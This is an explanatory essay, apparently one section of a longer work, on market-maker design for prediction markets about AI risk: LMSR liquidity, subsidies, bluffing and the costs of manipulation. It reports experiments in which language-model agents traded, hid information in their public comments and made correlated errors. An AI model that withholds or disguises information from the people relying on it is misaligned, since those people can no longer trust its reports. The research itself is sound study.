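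Some of the best-informed traders would work for AI companies and might not want their employers to see their bets. A sponsor might try to hide individual trades by adding random noise to the prices. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, prove that under general conditions a market maker that adds such noise can't both limit its loss and keep trades private, in a standard mathematical sense, unless the privacy protection weakens very quickly as the number of trades grows. A sponsor that wants to protect employees would need another method, such as restricting who can see the trading records.

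### More depth at one price means less at another

A different formula with the same worst-case loss can make the market more liquid in some states, but Chen and Pennock prove that it must also make the market less liquid in others. They measure liquidity at a given price by the number of shares it takes to move the price by one unit, which for the LMSR is b/(p·(1 − p)). Their proof covers market makers with smooth prices that treat all outcomes alike.

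With two outcomes, it is easy to see why. Each Yes share sold at price p costs the sponsor 1 − p if the event occurs, since it received p and must pay a dollar. If ρ(p) is the liquidity at price p, the market maker sells ρ(p)·dp shares while the price rises by dp. A market that opens at 50% can therefore lose at most the integral of

(1 − p)·ρ(p)

from p = 0.5 to p = 1. Extra depth at any price adds to this total, so if the loss is fixed, the designer has to remove depth somewhere else. For the LMSR, the integrand is b/p and the integral is b·ln(2), the ceiling from before.

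Chen and Pennock also work out the least a sponsor must risk to guarantee a minimum depth at every price. The LMSR is shallowest at 50%, where 400 shares move the price by one point if b = $10,000. A market maker that raised the price by the same amount for each share bought could guarantee that depth at every price while risking at most $5,000. The LMSR's largest possible loss is $6,931, and the extra $1,931 pays for greater depth near 0% and 100%, where the prices of rare events lie.

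A constant-product market maker, the type that Manifold uses, goes further in the same direction. Chen and Pennock studied a market maker with logarithmic utility, and with two outcomes its cost function can be rearranged into

(C + b − q_1)·(C + b − q_2) = b²,

which is the constant-product rule. They find that, for the same worst-case loss, the LMSR is deeper near 50% and the logarithmic-utility market maker is deeper near the extremes. If both open at 50%, their depths are equal at about 14% and 86%. At 5% the constant-product market maker is about 1.6 times as deep as the LMSR, and at 1% about 3.5 times.

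In Shabashev's example, a sponsor puts 100 Yes and 100 No shares into a constant-product pool, and traders buy Yes until the pool holds 10 Yes and 1,000 No. The price is then 99%, and if the answer is Yes, the sponsor has lost $90 of its $100. An LMSR market maker with the same $100 maximum loss would have lost almost $99 at that price. The constant-product pool still has a tenth of its subsidy left to pay traders who push the price higher.

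The extra depth looks attractive for rare risks, but the sponsor can lose more when no incident occurs. If a constant-product market opens at 5% with the same $29,957 ceiling, that loss can reach $1,577, against $513 under the LMSR. The sponsor's largest expected loss is $2,996 instead of $1,985. Manifold uses a weighted version of the rule so that a sponsor can put its whole subsidy in the pool at any opening price, but then traders who become certain can take nearly all of it whichever outcome occurs.

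The constant-product rule is also somewhat less convenient than the LMSR when there are more than two outcomes. *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (2022) considers two requirements: the price of a complete set of shares never changes, and the terms for exchanging two kinds of share don't depend on how many of the other kinds the market maker holds. Only the LMSR and a market maker with fixed exchange rates meet both, and the fixed-rate market maker is useless for forecasting because it never adjusts its prices. For linked AI questions, meeting both requirements seems a better reason to choose the LMSR than its depth at any particular price.

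Designers can also control when the subsidy is spent. In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) study how quickly a market maker loses money to traders as news arrives. If news shifts the log odds in steps of similar size, a constant-product market maker loses the same fraction of its remaining value at every price. By the same calculation, the fraction of its remaining subsidy that an LMSR market maker loses is about two-thirds as large at a price of 5% as at 50%.

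They also show how a sponsor can change the liquidity over time so that its expected losses follow a chosen schedule. This could help with a question that runs until 2040, because with a fixed b, early traders who move the price from 5% to 1% reduce the largest expected reward for everyone after them from $1,985 to $560.

### Letting the depth grow with trading

A sponsor often can't tell beforehand how many people will trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) therefore designed a variant of the LMSR that gets deeper as trading grows. It replaces the fixed b with a number proportional to the total shares outstanding:

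b(q) = α·Σ q_j,

where α is a small positive constant. The market can open with very little depth, so its largest loss can be close to zero, and it can even make a profit whichever outcome occurs.

Suppose the sponsor of a yes-or-no market sets α to 0.036 and starts the count at 1,000 shares of each kind, which nobody owns. Then b starts at $72, and the sponsor can lose at most $50. If trading brings the count to 100,000 shares of each kind, b is about $7,200, and the sponsor makes about $4,950 on either outcome.

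The profit comes from charging more than a dollar for a complete set. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) describes how Othman and colleagues kept the LMSR's path independence but gave up its constant price for complete sets, so that depth could grow with trading. In the example, Yes and No each cost 52.5 cents when the market is evenly balanced. When the probability is around 5%, Yes costs about 5.7 cents and No about 95.7, so someone who puts the chance between 4.3% and 5.7% has no reason to trade. The market then gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and that range is wide for a risk of about 5%.

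The blog Bayesian Investor raises a more serious objection, that the variant offers little reward to the first traders. If a question takes a lot of research, perhaps nobody will do it unless they expect heavy trading later. Hanson's version pays for that research from the start. So the variant suits an election better than a question about AI incidents, where there may be only three serious traders and the sponsor may need to pay the first one.

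### Earning the subsidy back

A venue could keep b fixed and try to recover its money through fees. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow*, analyse when this would work for a yes-or-no LMSR market that opens at 50%. The venue must set aside b·ln(2) before anyone trades in such a market. In the paper's model, all orders are the same size, and some traders are informed while others trade for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as hedging. The venue can see whether an order is for Yes or No, but not why the trader placed it. Any fee drives away some traders of both kinds.

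If b is very small, each order moves the price so far that traders have little profit left to pay fees from. If b is very large, traders pay the fees, but total fee income levels off while the reserve keeps growing in proportion to b. So for a given amount of traffic, fees can cover the reserve only in a middle range of b, and with too little traffic they can't cover it at any b.

In the baseline calculation, the venue needs about 72 potential orders to expect to recover its reserve with a uniform fee, or about 56 if it charges only the side that uninformed traders favour. To recover the reserve with 95% probability, it needs about 91 with the uniform fee or 76 with the one-sided fee. These last two numbers increase to about 411 and 319 if traffic rises and falls sharply for everyone at once.

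These calculations use invented inputs, not market data, and they describe very shallow markets. With about 64 potential orders and the one-sided fee, the venue can recover its reserve only if b is between 0.72 and 1.83 times what a single order would pay out. In that range, one order moves the price from 50% to between 63% and 80%. The model also calculates the cost of every order at the opening price instead of updating it as people trade.

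In the baseline, the one-sided fee does better than a uniform fee only if the venue is right at least about 60% of the time about which side uninformed traders favour. If it always charges the wrong side, it needs 78% more traffic than with the uniform fee. Traders can also avoid most of the fee by splitting their orders. A trader who cuts an order into ten equal pieces pays a tenth of the fee.

A specialised AI question would have few uninformed traders, so the people whose knowledge the sponsor wants to buy would pay most of the fees. Treating the subsidy for such a market as the price of the forecast is more realistic than treating it as a loan that traders will repay.

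## When the price is a good estimate of the probability

A trader in an LMSR market moves the price exactly to his own belief if he cares only about his expected profit, has enough money, and ignores the effect of his trade on later ones. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows that he then expects to earn b times the relative entropy between his belief and the price before his trade.

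Under these conditions, the price is the belief of whoever traded last, not an average. It reflects everyone's information only if each trader learns from the price before changing it. Suppose the billion-dollar question opens at 5%, and an evaluator finds evidence that is twice as likely if an incident is coming as if it isn't. She doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, moving the price to 9.5%. An insurance analyst then finds separate evidence that should triple the odds. If he triples the odds implied by the current price, he moves it to 24%, the correct probability given both findings. If he ignores the price and starts again from 5%, he moves it to 13.6%, which no longer reflects her evidence.

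Real traders rarely meet all three conditions. (They may also gain something outside the market from a false price, which is a separate problem.)

### Too little money, or too much caution

In the earlier example with b = $10,000, moving the price from 5% up to 10% cost $541, while moving it from 5% down to 1% cost $16,094. A trader with only $200 could raise the price to 6.9% or lower it to 4.9%. Three such traders could raise it to 10%, but lowering it to 1% would take eighty-one. So if traders have little money, the price of a rare risk is more likely to stay too high than too low.

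A trader who dislikes risk stops early even if he can afford to go on. Suppose the utility he gets from wealth W is −exp(−W/τ), where τ is his risk tolerance in dollars. Someone with a tolerance of $10,000 is roughly indifferent to a coin flip that wins him $10,000 or loses him $5,000. Let L(p) be the log odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)). After he buys x Yes shares, an extra dollar is worth less to him if the incident happens, by a factor of exp(−x/τ). If his belief is π, he therefore stops at the price p′ where

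L(p′) = L(π) − x/τ.

Moving the price from p to p′ takes x = b·[L(p′) − L(p)] shares. Substituting this gives

L(p′) = [τ·L(π) + b·L(p)]/(τ + b).

In log odds, a trader with risk tolerance τ moves the price a fraction τ/(τ + b) of the way to his belief. If b is $10,000 and the price starts at 5%, a trader who believes the probability is 10% and has a tolerance of $10,000 moves the price halfway, to 7.1%. With a tolerance of $2,000, he moves it a sixth of the way, to 5.6%. When b is larger, he expects to earn more from his information, but he moves the price a smaller fraction of the way to his belief.

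### Three sources of error

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, studies a market of risk-averse traders. It splits the gap between the price and the true probability into sampling error, market-maker bias and convergence error.

Sampling error arises because traders have noisy evidence. If they traded only with each other until nobody wanted to trade any more, the log odds of the price would be an average of their own log odds, weighted by risk tolerance, so a wealthy gambler would affect the price more than a cautious expert. If the traders' beliefs are independent and correct on average, the sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traders.

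Market-maker bias arises because traders deal with the LMSR program instead of each other. The program affects the final price like one more trader who has a risk tolerance of b and believes the opening price is the right probability. If ten traders each have a tolerance of $10,000 and b is also $10,000, the opening price gets one-eleventh of the weight. When b is small, the bias is nearly proportional to b.

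Convergence error is the error that remains because trading has not yet settled. It shrinks by a roughly constant fraction with each trade, and more slowly when b is small. To see why, suppose that an optimist who puts the probability at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 4% take turns trading, each with a tolerance of $10,000. If they traded only with each other, they would settle at 6.4%. The table shows the price after each trade in an LMSR market that opens at 5%.

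| | b = $1,000 | b = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's first trade | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Sceptic's first trade | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Optimist's second trade | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| Sceptic's second trade | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Price after many trades | 6.3% | 5.9% |

With the smaller b, each trader can move the price almost to his own belief with little risk. The price swings back and forth until both traders hold positions large enough to make them cautious. After twenty trades it is still moving between about 5.9% and 6.8%. With the larger b, the price settles quickly, but too close to the opening 5%.

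Dudík and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated ten traders betting on five outcomes. A larger b gave a smaller total error when the market closed after relatively few trades, but a larger error when it ran longer. They advise setting b in proportion to the traders' total risk tolerance, roughly the money they are willing to risk. A specialised AI question may get only a few dozen trades, which favours a fairly large b. A larger b also keeps the price closer to the sponsor's opening estimate, so that estimate matters more.

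They also compared an LMSR market with separate yes-or-no markets for each outcome, whose prices need not add up to 1. Neither design needed more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach the same accuracy. But the sponsor can lose much more on the separate markets. With 365 possible dates, their worst-case loss is at least 126b, against 5.9b for the LMSR.

The traders in this model never change their beliefs when they see the price move. The analyst who tripled the odds in the price did take it into account, so a market of thoughtful people would probably settle faster than the one in the model. But people who draw conclusions from each other's trades can also mislead each other.

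### Bluffing

Chen, Hanson and colleagues define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes. A trader has no reason to bluff on his last trade, but he may have one if he can trade again, depending on how his information relates to other traders' information.

Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and both are honest on their last trades. The final price then reflects everything they know. Their combined profit depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, so Alice can't change their expected total. She can raise her own expected profit only by lowering Bob's.

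Suppose first that Alice's and Bob's evidence overlaps. In an example from the paper, a factory has used either good or bad materials, and each customer sees whether their own product breaks within a month. The chance of a break is 1% with good materials and 10% with bad ones. Once the quality is fixed, the customers' observations are independent of each other. Alice can tell the market much of what Bob could tell it before he trades, and her best plan is to reveal everything she knows immediately. Honest trading is provably the only equilibrium, for any number of traders.

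Now suppose that Alice and Bob each see one of two independent coin flips, and the question is whether both coins came up heads. If Alice reveals that hers is heads, Bob's coin decides the answer and his information becomes more valuable, so she would rather let him go first or mislead him.

The paper derives an equilibrium for a version of this game in which Alice can only be honest or act as if she has heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Suppose b = $10,000 and the price opens at 25%, the chance of two heads. If Alice has tails and is honest, she moves the price to practically zero and makes $2,877. If she bluffs, she raises it to 50%, which costs her $4,055 because she knows the answer is No. Half the time, Bob also has tails and moves the price to practically zero, so she loses the $4,055. The other half of the time, he has heads and raises the price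 to 75%. She then makes $13,863 by moving it to practically zero, for a net gain of $9,808. Her average profit from bluffing is also $2,877, so she has no reason to prefer either strategy.

Bob stops at 75% because he knows the other trader might be bluffing. If he trusted her completely, he would move the price almost to 100%, and she could make a very large profit by bluffing and then correcting the price. Honest trading therefore can't be an equilibrium here.

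Traders who delay revealing what they know can make the price as inaccurate as traders who deceive. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove that when traders hold independent pieces of information and the number of turns is fixed, anyone whose last turn comes after another trader's reveals nothing until that trader has finished. Chen and colleagues show that when there is no fixed last turn, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades. The price may still approach the right answer, and Gao and colleagues cite a theorem by Ostrovsky that gives a condition under which it does so in any equilibrium. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved much as the theory predicts when everyone knew the order of trading.

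AI questions are likely to contain both kinds of information. Two evaluators who separately test a model for the same dangerous ability have overlapping evidence and should hurry to trade. But suppose an incident requires both a capable model and a careless operator. An evaluator who knows about the model and an engineer who knows about the operator are then more like Alice and Bob with their coins, and each has a reason to hold back. The final price may be a good estimate, but a government would want to use the price years before the question closes, when these traders may still be waiting or bluffing.

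Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the stakes of later trades, so that waiting and bluffing pay less. If Alice's second trade in the coin game counted for only 80% as much, she would bluff about 21% of the time instead of 33%. They prove that under this rule, with two traders who hold independent information, the expected error falls exponentially as trading continues. But in their model, traders receive all their information before the market opens. On a question that runs for years, traders would earn less for new evidence just because it came late, so the rule seems better suited to short markets.

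### AI agents with pieces of the answer

Language models could trade on specialised questions that attract too few human traders. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether they can combine private information by trading in an LMSR market. Three agents each started with £1,000 and traded in turn for three, six or nine rounds. The liquidity parameter was equivalent to b = £100, so the agents had more than enough money to move the price almost anywhere.

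The agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, each with an even chance of being true, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Together the agents always had enough information to work out the answer. The table shows the four versions and the median market's final probability for the correct answer in each.

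| Version | Each agent knows | The answer is Yes if | Actual facts | Probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true | Almost 100% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two true, one false | Almost 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | 73% |
| Very hard | The other two agents' facts | Exactly two are true | All true | 50% |

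The very hard version is an old logic puzzle in a different form. Each agent sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true, so the first two agents should leave the price at 50%. The third agent has to reason that if his hidden fact were false, the second agent could have worked out that the answer was Yes and would have moved the price to 100%. Since she didn't, his fact must be true and the answer is No. The models could describe the puzzle when asked in a separate session, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

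These results come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight fairly small models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The medians don't reflect some extreme failures. In over 19% of the very hard markets, the final price gave the truth a probability of less than about two in a billion. In April, he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions but no better on the very hard one. However, their failed markets tended to end near 50% instead of at the wrong extreme, so they were less likely to give false confidence to anyone relying on the price.

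He also told some agents to maximise their profit in the current round and others to maximise it over all rounds. This made no detectable difference to accuracy, and neither did making the markets longer or letting the agents post public comments. The agents hid information in their comments, but they became more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew that the market would last for nine rounds. Galanis concludes that they weren't carrying out a plan across rounds. They may therefore be worse at bluffing than the theory assumes, though that may not hold for more capable models.

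### Many agents, few opinions

A sponsor could run thousands of AI traders cheaply, but sampling error shrinks with more traders only if their errors are independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI traders' errors were from independent. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions in an LMSR market with b = 100. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer.

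The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, was about 0.70. The authors convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters with a formula from survey sampling:

N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ).

For N = 10, this is about 1.4. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would add almost nothing. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent answering alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the market helped. Markets with 5 to 40 agents scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

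The paper traces much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In the Tulu 3 family of models, whose developers published versions from before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. But the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a sponsor would not necessarily be better off with the earlier, more independent version. Mixing models from different developers seems more promising. The correlation between different model families was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

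The exact numbers may not carry over to other markets. TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than they would be on other questions. The agents bet by a fixed rule, staking a fraction of their wealth equal to the gap between their confidence and the price, which is not the most profitable way to trade in an LMSR market. Begin and colleagues also tested only small and medium-sized models. But in any market where every trader has learned the same mistake, no choice of b will remove it from the price.

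Neither experiment shows whether AI traders can price rare events. In the first, the agents' combined information always determined the answer, so the ideal final price was 0% or 100%, and every market opened at 30%, 50% or 70%. In the second, each question already had a known answer, and the researchers counted how often the market picked it. A market that priced a 1% risk at 5% would get a perfect score on that test, even though its estimate was five times the true risk. The agents in the second experiment also usually claimed to be 90% to 100% confident, however accurate they were, which suggests they may be poor at telling small probabilities apart.

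A proper test would need many settled questions about unlikely events. It would take about 400 independent questions to tell with reasonable confidence whether events priced at 3% happen only 1% of the time.

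## What it costs to push the price away from the truth

A manipulator in an LMSR market has to put up money to move the price, and if he moves it away from the true probability, he loses some of that money on average. The average loss can be much smaller than the amount he puts up. Suppose the billion-dollar question stands at 5%, which is correct, and an AI developer wants it to stand at 1% when legislators vote on a safety law. With b = $10,000, the developer has to put up $16,094 and loses $413 on average.

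### The stake and the expected loss

To lower the price of Yes from p to r, the manipulator buys No shares. The number of Yes shares outstanding stays the same, so by the earlier relation b·ln(p_i) = q_i − C(q), the cost function rises by

b·ln(p) − b·ln(r) = b·ln(p/r).

That is what he pays. To raise the price, he buys Yes shares instead. The number of No shares then stays the same while the price of No falls from 1 − p to 1 − r, so he pays

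b·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

Either amount is also the most he can lose, since his shares may pay nothing. He can't use the money for anything else until settlement unless he sells the shares first. Shabashev points out that this stake grows without limit as the target price approaches 0% or 100%.

The average loss comes from the scoring-rule payments, b·ln(r/p) if the incident happens and b·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If p is the true probability, his expected loss is

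b × [p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))],

which is b times the relative entropy of p from r. This formula covers pushes in both directions. The table gives some examples with b = $10,000, each starting from a correct price.

| Push | Manipulator's stake | His expected loss | Stake needed to undo the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | $16,094 | $5,108 | $5,878 |
| 5% to 1% | $16,094 | $413 | $412 |
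| 5% to 4% | $2,231 | $12 | $105 |
| 5% to 10% | $541 | $167 | $6,931 |
| 5% to 20% | $1,719 | $939 | $13,863 |

Pushing 50% to 90% takes the same stake as pushing 5% to 1%, because both pushes divide the price of one side by five. But a manipulator who starts at 50% loses the stake half the time, while one who starts at 5% loses it one time in twenty and makes $412 otherwise. Making a rare risk look rarer is therefore cheap on average, though it takes a lot of capital. Exaggerating the risk takes less capital but costs more on average. Raising 5% to 20% takes only $1,719 but loses an average of $939.

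A manipulator with private information gives up more than the table shows. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) measures the cost of a false report against what the same trader would have earned by reporting honestly. Suppose the developer's own tests suggest that the chance of an incident is 10%, while the market price is 5%. The developer would expect to make $207 by moving the price to 10% and to lose $1,238 by moving it to 1%. The false report therefore costs it $1,445, which is b times the relative entropy of 10% from 1%.

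None of these sums would deter a large company. If a price of 1% were worth $10 million to the developer, one uncorrected push would be unprofitable only if b were at least about $242 million. The sponsor would need a reserve of about $725 million to open a market of that size at 5%. Lost interest adds a little deterrence, unless the venue pays interest on deposits. At 4% a year, $16,094 would have earned $644 in a year, more than the expected loss. (Polymarket introduced a 4% reward of this kind on some long-dated markets in 2025, according to Shabashev.) If the developer also had to give up a year's interest, b of about $95 million would be enough, but that is still far beyond any research budget.

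### The argument that manipulation is expensive

The case for thinking that manipulation is expensive therefore depends on other traders. It has five premises:

1. Moving the price takes money.
2. Holding a position at a false price loses money on average.
3. Other traders notice that the price is false.
4. They have enough money and confidence to correct it.
5. The manipulator's total cost, including the cost of pushing again after each correction, exceeds his benefit.

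Suppose the developer has pushed the price from 5% to 1%, and an insurance analyst still believes the probability is 5%. The analyst can bring the price back to 5% by buying Yes shares for $412. If he is right, he earns $413 on average, which is also the developer's average loss. The sponsor neither gains nor loses from the two trades together, because the market is back where it started. If the developer still wants a price of 1%, it has to stake another $16,094 and expect to lose another $413.

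The analyst needs only about a fortieth of the developer's stake to undo the push, so the market is easier to defend against someone who understates a rare risk. Someone who exaggerates the risk has the advantage, because undoing a push from 5% to 20% takes about eight times the stake of the push itself. But a small b makes even repeated pushes affordable. At b = $10,000, the developer would have to push the price down about 24,200 times before its expected losses reached $10 million. By then it would have staked about $390 million in total, so it might run out of capital long before the losses outweighed the benefit.

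Under the formula, a trader must pay to move the price, but a round trip is free. A developer that buys on the morning of the vote and sells that evening recovers the full $16,094 unless someone else trades in between. If the analyst has already brought the price back to 5%, selling the shares returns only $14,596, a certain loss of $1,498. The developer would then do better to keep the shares and accept an average loss of $413. If the analyst corrects the price only on the day after the vote, the legislators will have voted without the correction and the developer will already have sold at no loss.

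By the formula, pushing the price away from the truth loses money on average, but the $413 overstates what the push costs the developer's owners. The developer loses its stake only if the incident happens, and by then it may be facing lawsuits it can't pay. If the incident would bankrupt the company anyway, its owners have little to lose from the bet, and in the 95% of cases where the incident doesn't happen, the company makes a profit.

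For small pushes, the loss also shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Pushing the price from 5% to 4% costs $12 on average, and the trader who corrects it can expect to earn only about $12. *manipulating futures markets* (2004), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that an experienced manipulator would be much more patient than one who drives a price from 55 to 10 in one go. Splitting a push into small orders saves no money in an LMSR market, but each order is less conspicuous and gives other traders less reason to respond.

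Other traders can see that the price has moved, but not why. A large purchase of No shares might come from a developer that wants to defeat a law or from an evaluator who has just finished a reassuring set of tests. Suppose the analyst thinks these explanations are equally likely, and would put the chance of an incident at 5% if the buyer is the developer and 1% if it is the evaluator. His estimate is then 3%, and he will leave the price there. The developer gets half of what it wanted with a single purchase, even though the analyst suspects manipulation.

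*Reputation Markets* (2008), which models markets in online ratings, finds that pseudonyms don't help a manipulator distort a rating. Pseudonyms don't reduce the cost of moving the price in an LMSR market either, but a company that trades through several accounts might make its purchases look like the independent opinions of several people.

**Correctors have money and confidence.** The 2004 post objects that Hanson's theory assumes traders don't mind risk. A reply on the same page says the theory is about thin markets, where people stake only a small part of their wealth. That seems a fair answer for someone deciding whether to risk $412, but it is weaker when the manipulator pushes the price repeatedly, because the correctors' positions grow each time.

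Suppose the developer pushes the price back down immediately after every correction, keeping it close to 1%. For each Yes share that a corrector buys for 1 cent, the developer buys a No share for 99 cents. If the true chance is 5%, the developer loses an average of 4 cents per No share. The rule for cautious traders in the previous section implies that correctors with a combined risk tolerance of $1 million stop buying when they hold about 1.65 million Yes shares. By then they have spent only about $16,500 but stand to win over $1.6 million, so an extra dollar of winnings is worth about a fifth as much to them as it was at the start.

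At that point the developer has lost about $66,000 on average and has about $1.6 million tied up, and the price is still 1%. The correctors would need a combined risk tolerance of about $150 million for the developer's expected losses to reach $10 million. New traders could join them, but a specialised AI question would probably not attract enough. Raising b wouldn't solve the problem either, because cautious traders would then undo a smaller part of each push.

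The blog post *prediction market manipulation* (2010), about the New Zealand exchange iPredict, argues that prices can stay wrong for a very long time if traders aren't allowed to make large deposits. Limited budgets can also hide what traders know. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proves that in a market with three outcomes, there are budgets at which traders with a range of beliefs will all make the same trade. Nobody can then work out a trader's belief from the trade, even if everyone knows the budget.

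Whether the total cost of manipulation exceeds the benefit depends on who wants the false price. A hobbyist with $500 can't keep a price at 1% against even a few alert traders. A company with $10 million at stake probably can, unless rich traders with good information of their own correct it. Manipulation has failed in some experiments and succeeded in others. In a laboratory study by Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), single-minded and well-funded manipulators destroyed the information in the price.

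### How a manipulator could improve the price

Hanson even argues that manipulators can be good for a market. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) adapt economist Albert Kyle's standard model of financial markets. In Kyle's basic version, one trader knows what an asset is worth, and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Competing market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

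The informed trader hides his orders among those of the noise traders. If the noise doubles, he can trade twice as much without being easier to detect. His expected profit doubles, but the price is exactly as accurate as before, because his extra trading offsets the extra noise. If information costs money to collect, the larger profit justifies collecting more of it, which makes the price more accurate.

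Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how much it varies. Hanson and Oprea find that the average target has no effect on the price, because traders correct for it. If everyone knows that developers usually want a lower price, for example, traders allow for that. They can't correct for the variation around the average, so it acts like noise and attracts informed traders. A more unpredictable manipulator can therefore make the price more accurate on average.

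Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* applies this to a proposed market on climate change. The journalist Matt Yglesias had objected that coal and oil companies would happily lose money in such a market to defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson replies that a manipulator who buys more does raise the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. But he argues that when manipulators might be present, other people trade more and do more research because they expect to win money from the manipulators. This makes the price more accurate, averaged over everything a manipulator might want. He calls this a presumption, not an absolute guarantee.

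Averaging seems right for a legislator who has to use the price without knowing what the manipulator wants that day. The model's other assumptions are harder to accept for an AI question. Its traders don't mind risk, have unlimited budgets and pay no trading costs. There is one manipulator, and everyone knows how strongly he wants to influence the price. The model therefore assumes that correctors have money and confidence, which looked like the weakest part of the argument.

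Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, add that the result doesn't cover market scoring rules. In Kyle's model, market makers who know that developers tend to push the price down can discount a suspicious sale before they set the price. An LMSR program moves the price by the same amount regardless of who trades or why, so someone else has to spend money to counter a suspicious sale.

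### A manipulator who ignores his losses

Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who wants the price as high as possible and doesn't care how much he loses in the market. They had in mind markets that predict how many citations a scientific paper will get. An assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision might pay more than a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar, if doing so made his paper look important. The same analysis applies to someone who wants a low price, such as the developer.

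In this model, the manipulator, who has no information of his own, trades first, and an honest trader follows. The outcome depends on how likely the honest trader thinks it is that the first trader is a manipulator.

If a later trader is certain that someone is manipulating the price, she ignores his trade and moves the price to her own estimate, so his push achieves nothing, however much he spends. (If he trades last, he can leave the price wherever he likes.) If she suspects nothing, he pretends to have the most extreme evidence an honest trader could have, and she believes him.

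If the second trader is unsure whether the first is a manipulator, a manipulator who claims the most extreme evidence may arouse too much suspicion. Suppose the market opens at 5% and there is a 20% chance that the first trader is a manipulator who wants a low price. An honest first trader would move the price to 1% if she had very reassuring evidence (a 10% chance), to 3% if she had mildly reassuring evidence (a 40% chance), and to 7.4% otherwise. The second trader has no evidence of her own, so she can only judge the first trader's move.

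If the manipulator always claimed 1%, most claims of 1% would be false, and the second trader would move the price back to about 3.9%. He would do better to claim 3%, which she would trust. In equilibrium, he claims 1% three-fifths of the time and 3% two-fifths of the time, and she moves the price to 3.4% after either claim. He therefore lowers the price from 5% to 3.4% even though she knows the odds that he is cheating and reasons perfectly. The price also ends at 3.4% when an honest evaluator has excellent evidence for 1%, because the second trader can't tell the evaluator from the manipulator.

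Hanson and Oprea's manipulator stops when the next push costs more than it is worth, while Huang and Shoham's never stops. A real developer would be somewhere in between, but much closer to Huang and Shoham's manipulator when b = $10,000 and millions of dollars are at stake.

### Trade limits

To counter manipulation, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far anyone can move the price in one turn. They designed the limit for the case where honest traders don't suspect manipulation, which is when a manipulator does the most damage.

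Suppose the limit is one percentage point per turn and the price is 5%. The developer's trader moves it to 4%, and an evaluator then moves it to 4.6%. She could have moved it to 5%, so everyone can tell what she believes from where she stopped. The developer's trader uses his full limit every turn because he is pretending to have extreme evidence. Huang and Shoham therefore suggest stopping the market when all but one of the traders have shown what they believe. The remaining trader is probably the manipulator, and the price reflects less of his false information then than it would later.

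If the limit isn't too small, a market without a manipulator provably still reaches the right price, only more slowly. Simulations tested markets with two to four traders. With two traders and small enough limits, the manipulator's chance of being the last to reveal himself was usually above 80%, compared with 50% without limits. On average, stopping early gave a more accurate price at every limit tested. In the best cases, the remaining error was about a tenth of what it would have been with continued trading. When the manipulator was not the last, stopping early made almost no difference. Smaller limits usually helped, but below a certain size they could make the price less accurate, because the honest trader needed several turns to reveal anything.

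The limits worked worst when honest traders also tended to have evidence near the manipulator's extreme, which is a problem for rare risks. If most honest evaluators have reassuring evidence, a developer who claims to have very reassuring evidence looks much like them, although someone who exaggerates the risk would stand out.

In Huang and Shoham's model, traders take turns in a fixed order, have all their evidence at the start, and don't plan ahead. In an open market, the developer could use ten accounts and get ten turns. On a question that runs for years, new evidence keeps arriving, so there is no natural point when everyone has revealed what they know. A limit in percentage points also does little to stop someone pushing down the price of a rare risk. With a limit of two points per trade, it takes 28 trades to raise the price from 5% to 60% after alarming news, but only two to lower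 it from 5% to 1%. A limit on the change in log odds would treat the two moves more evenly.

### Manipulators who want to be believed

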